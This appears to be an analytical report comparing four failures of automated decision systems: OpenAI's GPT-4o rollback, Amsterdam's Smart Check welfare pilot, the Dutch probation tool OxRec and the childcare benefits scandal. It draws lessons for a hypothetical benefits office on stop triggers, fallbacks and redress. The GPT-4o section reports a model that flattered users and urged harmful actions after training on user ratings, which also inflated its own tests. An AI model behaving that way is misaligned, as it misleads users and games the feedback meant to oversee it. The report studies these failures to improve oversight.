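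The A/B test results were also poor evidence. OpenAI thinks one cause of the fault was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so the fault could easily have improved the results.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. The benefits office could do the same, making a partial fix within hours and a complete one when it is safe.

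OpenAI has since promised that behaviour problems can block a launch, even when the only evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process. OpenAI does not mention trying to find people who had acted on the model's advice during those days. Finding them would be hard, since someone who sent an angry message at the model's urging may never connect the two, but it would have been easy to warn everyone who had used the model that weekend.

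### Amsterdam tests and drops Smart Check

Amsterdam had more warning and more time. When people there apply for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application using 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. People still made the final decisions.

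Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which is rare. They wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and foreigners, while the first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged men and foreigners more often. The city chose to compare the share of each group's applicants that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* puts these shares at 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones. However, a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong (39.6% against 33.3%), so a fairness measure based on that share would have shown bias against Dutch applicants instead.

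The city then gave less weight in the training data to cases where people with a non-Western nationality had made real errors, and more weight to cases where Western nationals had. On test data, the gap between these groups almost disappeared.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model to test whether it was unbiased and better than the caseworkers. It failed both tests. It flagged more applications than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding those that deserved investigation. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others.

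Lighthouse Reports blames the extra flags on a cutoff that was too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the cutoff, but that would not have explained why the bias had reversed. The reversal might be partly due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men, a 22% higher rate among 800 women would be 12.2%, and the 2.2-point difference would be within the margin of error of about 3 points.

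The project team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot was over, and he later said it would have been very hard to justify a pilot with so much bias. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register gives September as the end date. Smart Check was therefore already out of use when the results reached the council, and the city had to decide whether to restart it. That is a good reason to give every pilot an end date, because the system then stays off if an official hesitates.

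In March 2022, an advisory council of welfare recipients and advocates had asked the city to drop the project, but the council had no power to stop it. The city estimated that Smart Check cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Amsterdam could easily withdraw the model because the caseworkers were still there, but withdrawing it did not clearly make the process fairer. The caseworkers, like the pilot, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions and has postponed it several times. It is also unclear how well the pilot could compare the model with the caseworkers. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old screening, which left nothing to compare it with. Neither source mentions any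 apology or payment to people the pilot had wrongly flagged.

### The Dutch probation service pauses OxRec

On 12 February 2026 the Dutch probation service stopped using OxRec, a tool that predicts whether suspects and offenders will commit another crime. Staff had to use it when they advised prosecutors and judges, and did so about 44,000 times a year, according to Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026). The tool is a formula with 13 inputs, so some lawyers question whether it counts as AI. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use it in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* to ask where statistics ends and AI begins. The Dutch justice inspectorate treats it as a high-risk system under the AI Act.

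The inspectorate's report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), found that the software had contained mistakes since the service adopted it in 2018. It applied the formula for prisoners to people outside prison and vice versa, gave drug problems too little weight, and treated everyone as free of severe mental illness. The inspectorate ran all possible combinations of answers through the faulty and the correct calculations. For reoffending in general, 14.4% of the results fell into a risk category that was too low and 6.7% into one that was too high. For violent reoffending, about 6% were in the wrong category. The shares among real people may differ, because some combinations of answers are more common than others.

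No monitoring system detected this in seven years, although anyone could have found it by comparing the code with the published formula. For example, the published weight for drug problems is 0.571, but the software used 0.512. The service had no clear policy for checking its tools. In 2020 a law professor had warned that OxRec might lead to ethnic profiling, partly because it uses a neighbourhood score and income. The service decided that OxRec did not discriminate and took no action.

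The inspectorate told the probation service's directors about its first findings in July 2025. It thought the obvious course was to repair the faults quickly or suspend the tool, but the service warned that stopping would badly disrupt its work. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and paused OxRec seven months after learning of the findings, on the day the report went to parliament. At 44,000 uses a year, staff would have used it about 25,000 times in those seven months. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) attributes the delay to the careful preparation needed for a responsible pause. A fallback process written in 2018 would have avoided most of that delay.

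Staff now assess people with a structured questionnaire and their own judgement, and a colleague may check the result. Before the pause, staff had heard on an internal podcast that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin. If that was true, the service has replaced a faulty tool with guesswork, and if it was false, the podcast had encouraged staff to trust the faulty tool too much. The service could have found out by measuring how well staff predicted reoffending without the tool.

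The ministry regrets the errors but says nobody can establish whether they changed any advice or sentence, because a human judgement can't be reconstructed afterwards. That is a fair point about the advice, but the service can probably recalculate the scores. The inspectorate notes that the service could have retrained OxRec on data collected since 2018, which suggests it still has the answers staff entered. It could run them through the correct formula, list the people whose category was too high, and start with those still in prison or under supervision. If staff had written down their own estimates before opening the tool, the service could also trace its effect on their advice.

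### Redress after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the government set out to find and compensate everyone it had harmed. The tax authority had used a risk model to look for fraudulent claims. The model adapted from its own experience and flagged people without Dutch nationality more often, with no meaningful human oversight, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes or broke up. The model became public knowledge in 2019, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

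About 69,000 people applied for redress before registration closed at the end of 2023, and the government has recognised just over 43,000 as victims. According to *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), on the government's own website, Rijksoverheid, these victims got back the money the state had wrongly reclaimed and received at least €30,000 each in compensation, as well as help with debts and free legal aid.

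Many parents had lost more than that, such as a house or a job. About 19,000 applied for additional damages, and by March 2026 the government had paid 3,300 of them. About 9,000 were waiting for a commission that works out each family's actual losses. According to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), clearing that queue would have taken another 15 years, so the government asked those parents to switch to one of two faster routes that mostly pay standard amounts. One of these routes was still too slow in September. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that it handled about 300 cases a month and needed to handle at least 675 to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027.

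The number of people owed money may still grow. A court ruling published on 25 November held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

The government has also paid many people who may not have been victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. At €30,000 each, that is at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the error delayed help for the real victims. The ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said that nobody could draw a firm conclusion without reassessing every file, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven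 niets terug te betalen* (2026). The ministry does not plan to ask for the money back.

Using records better might have prevented some of this. For years the government assumed that the authority had stopped parents' benefits without warning them. In one case, a family received about €690,000, and a court later found that the authority had repeatedly written to ask for proof. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*, the state's auditors did not examine the register of those letters until 2025, and then found it correct and complete. The family's lawyer disputes the court's reasoning and will probably appeal.

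There is a good argument for paying these parents generously without much proof, because they had already suffered from officials who demanded documents and didn't believe them. But every wrong payment also takes staff time away from real victims who are still waiting.

The benefits office would face the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose it discovers a fault that lasted three months, during which caseworkers confirmed 3,648 refusals, 1,176 of them wrongly. If the office paid everyone, about two-thirds of the recipients would be ineligible. If it waited for appeals, it would reach only about 15% of the people it had wronged. Deciding all 3,648 claims again would take 1,824 hours at half an hour each, or about 11 months of one person's work, so a team of six could finish in two months. The office can do this only if it has kept the files and knows which version of the system handled each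 claim.

### What the four cases had ready

| | Limit set in advance | Could the people who saw the problem stop the system? | Time to act | Were those harmed found and paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None for sycophancy | Testers could not, and company leaders chose to launch | About five days from first release to full rollback | No search reported |
| Smart Check | Two criteria, but no numerical limit reported | The advisory council could not, but the responsible official could | About two months from end of use to final decision | No payments reported |
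| OxRec | None | The inspectorate recommended, and the service decided | Seven months from warning to pause | No |
| Childcare benefits | None reported | No meaningful oversight | Six years of false accusations | Yes, but slowly and often inaccurately |

None of these cases had a trigger like the benefits office's, with a number and an action fixed in advance. A number would have helped with Smart Check, where the two sides saw the results and then argued about whether to continue, but not with GPT-4o, because nobody was measuring sycophancy.

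The organisations that responded fastest had a fallback. OpenAI could return to its previous model and Amsterdam to its caseworkers, while the probation service needed months to prepare for working without a tool it had made compulsory.

The benefits office also needs a rule for problems that no metric covers, like the one GPT-4o's testers noticed. It could let any two caseworkers together halt the system for two working days while the people responsible for suspension review the evidence. If the alarm was false, the roughly 950 claims arriving during the pause would wait up to two days longer than usual. Caseworkers who raise an alarm in good faith should not have to justify it in their appraisals, or they will soon stop raising them.
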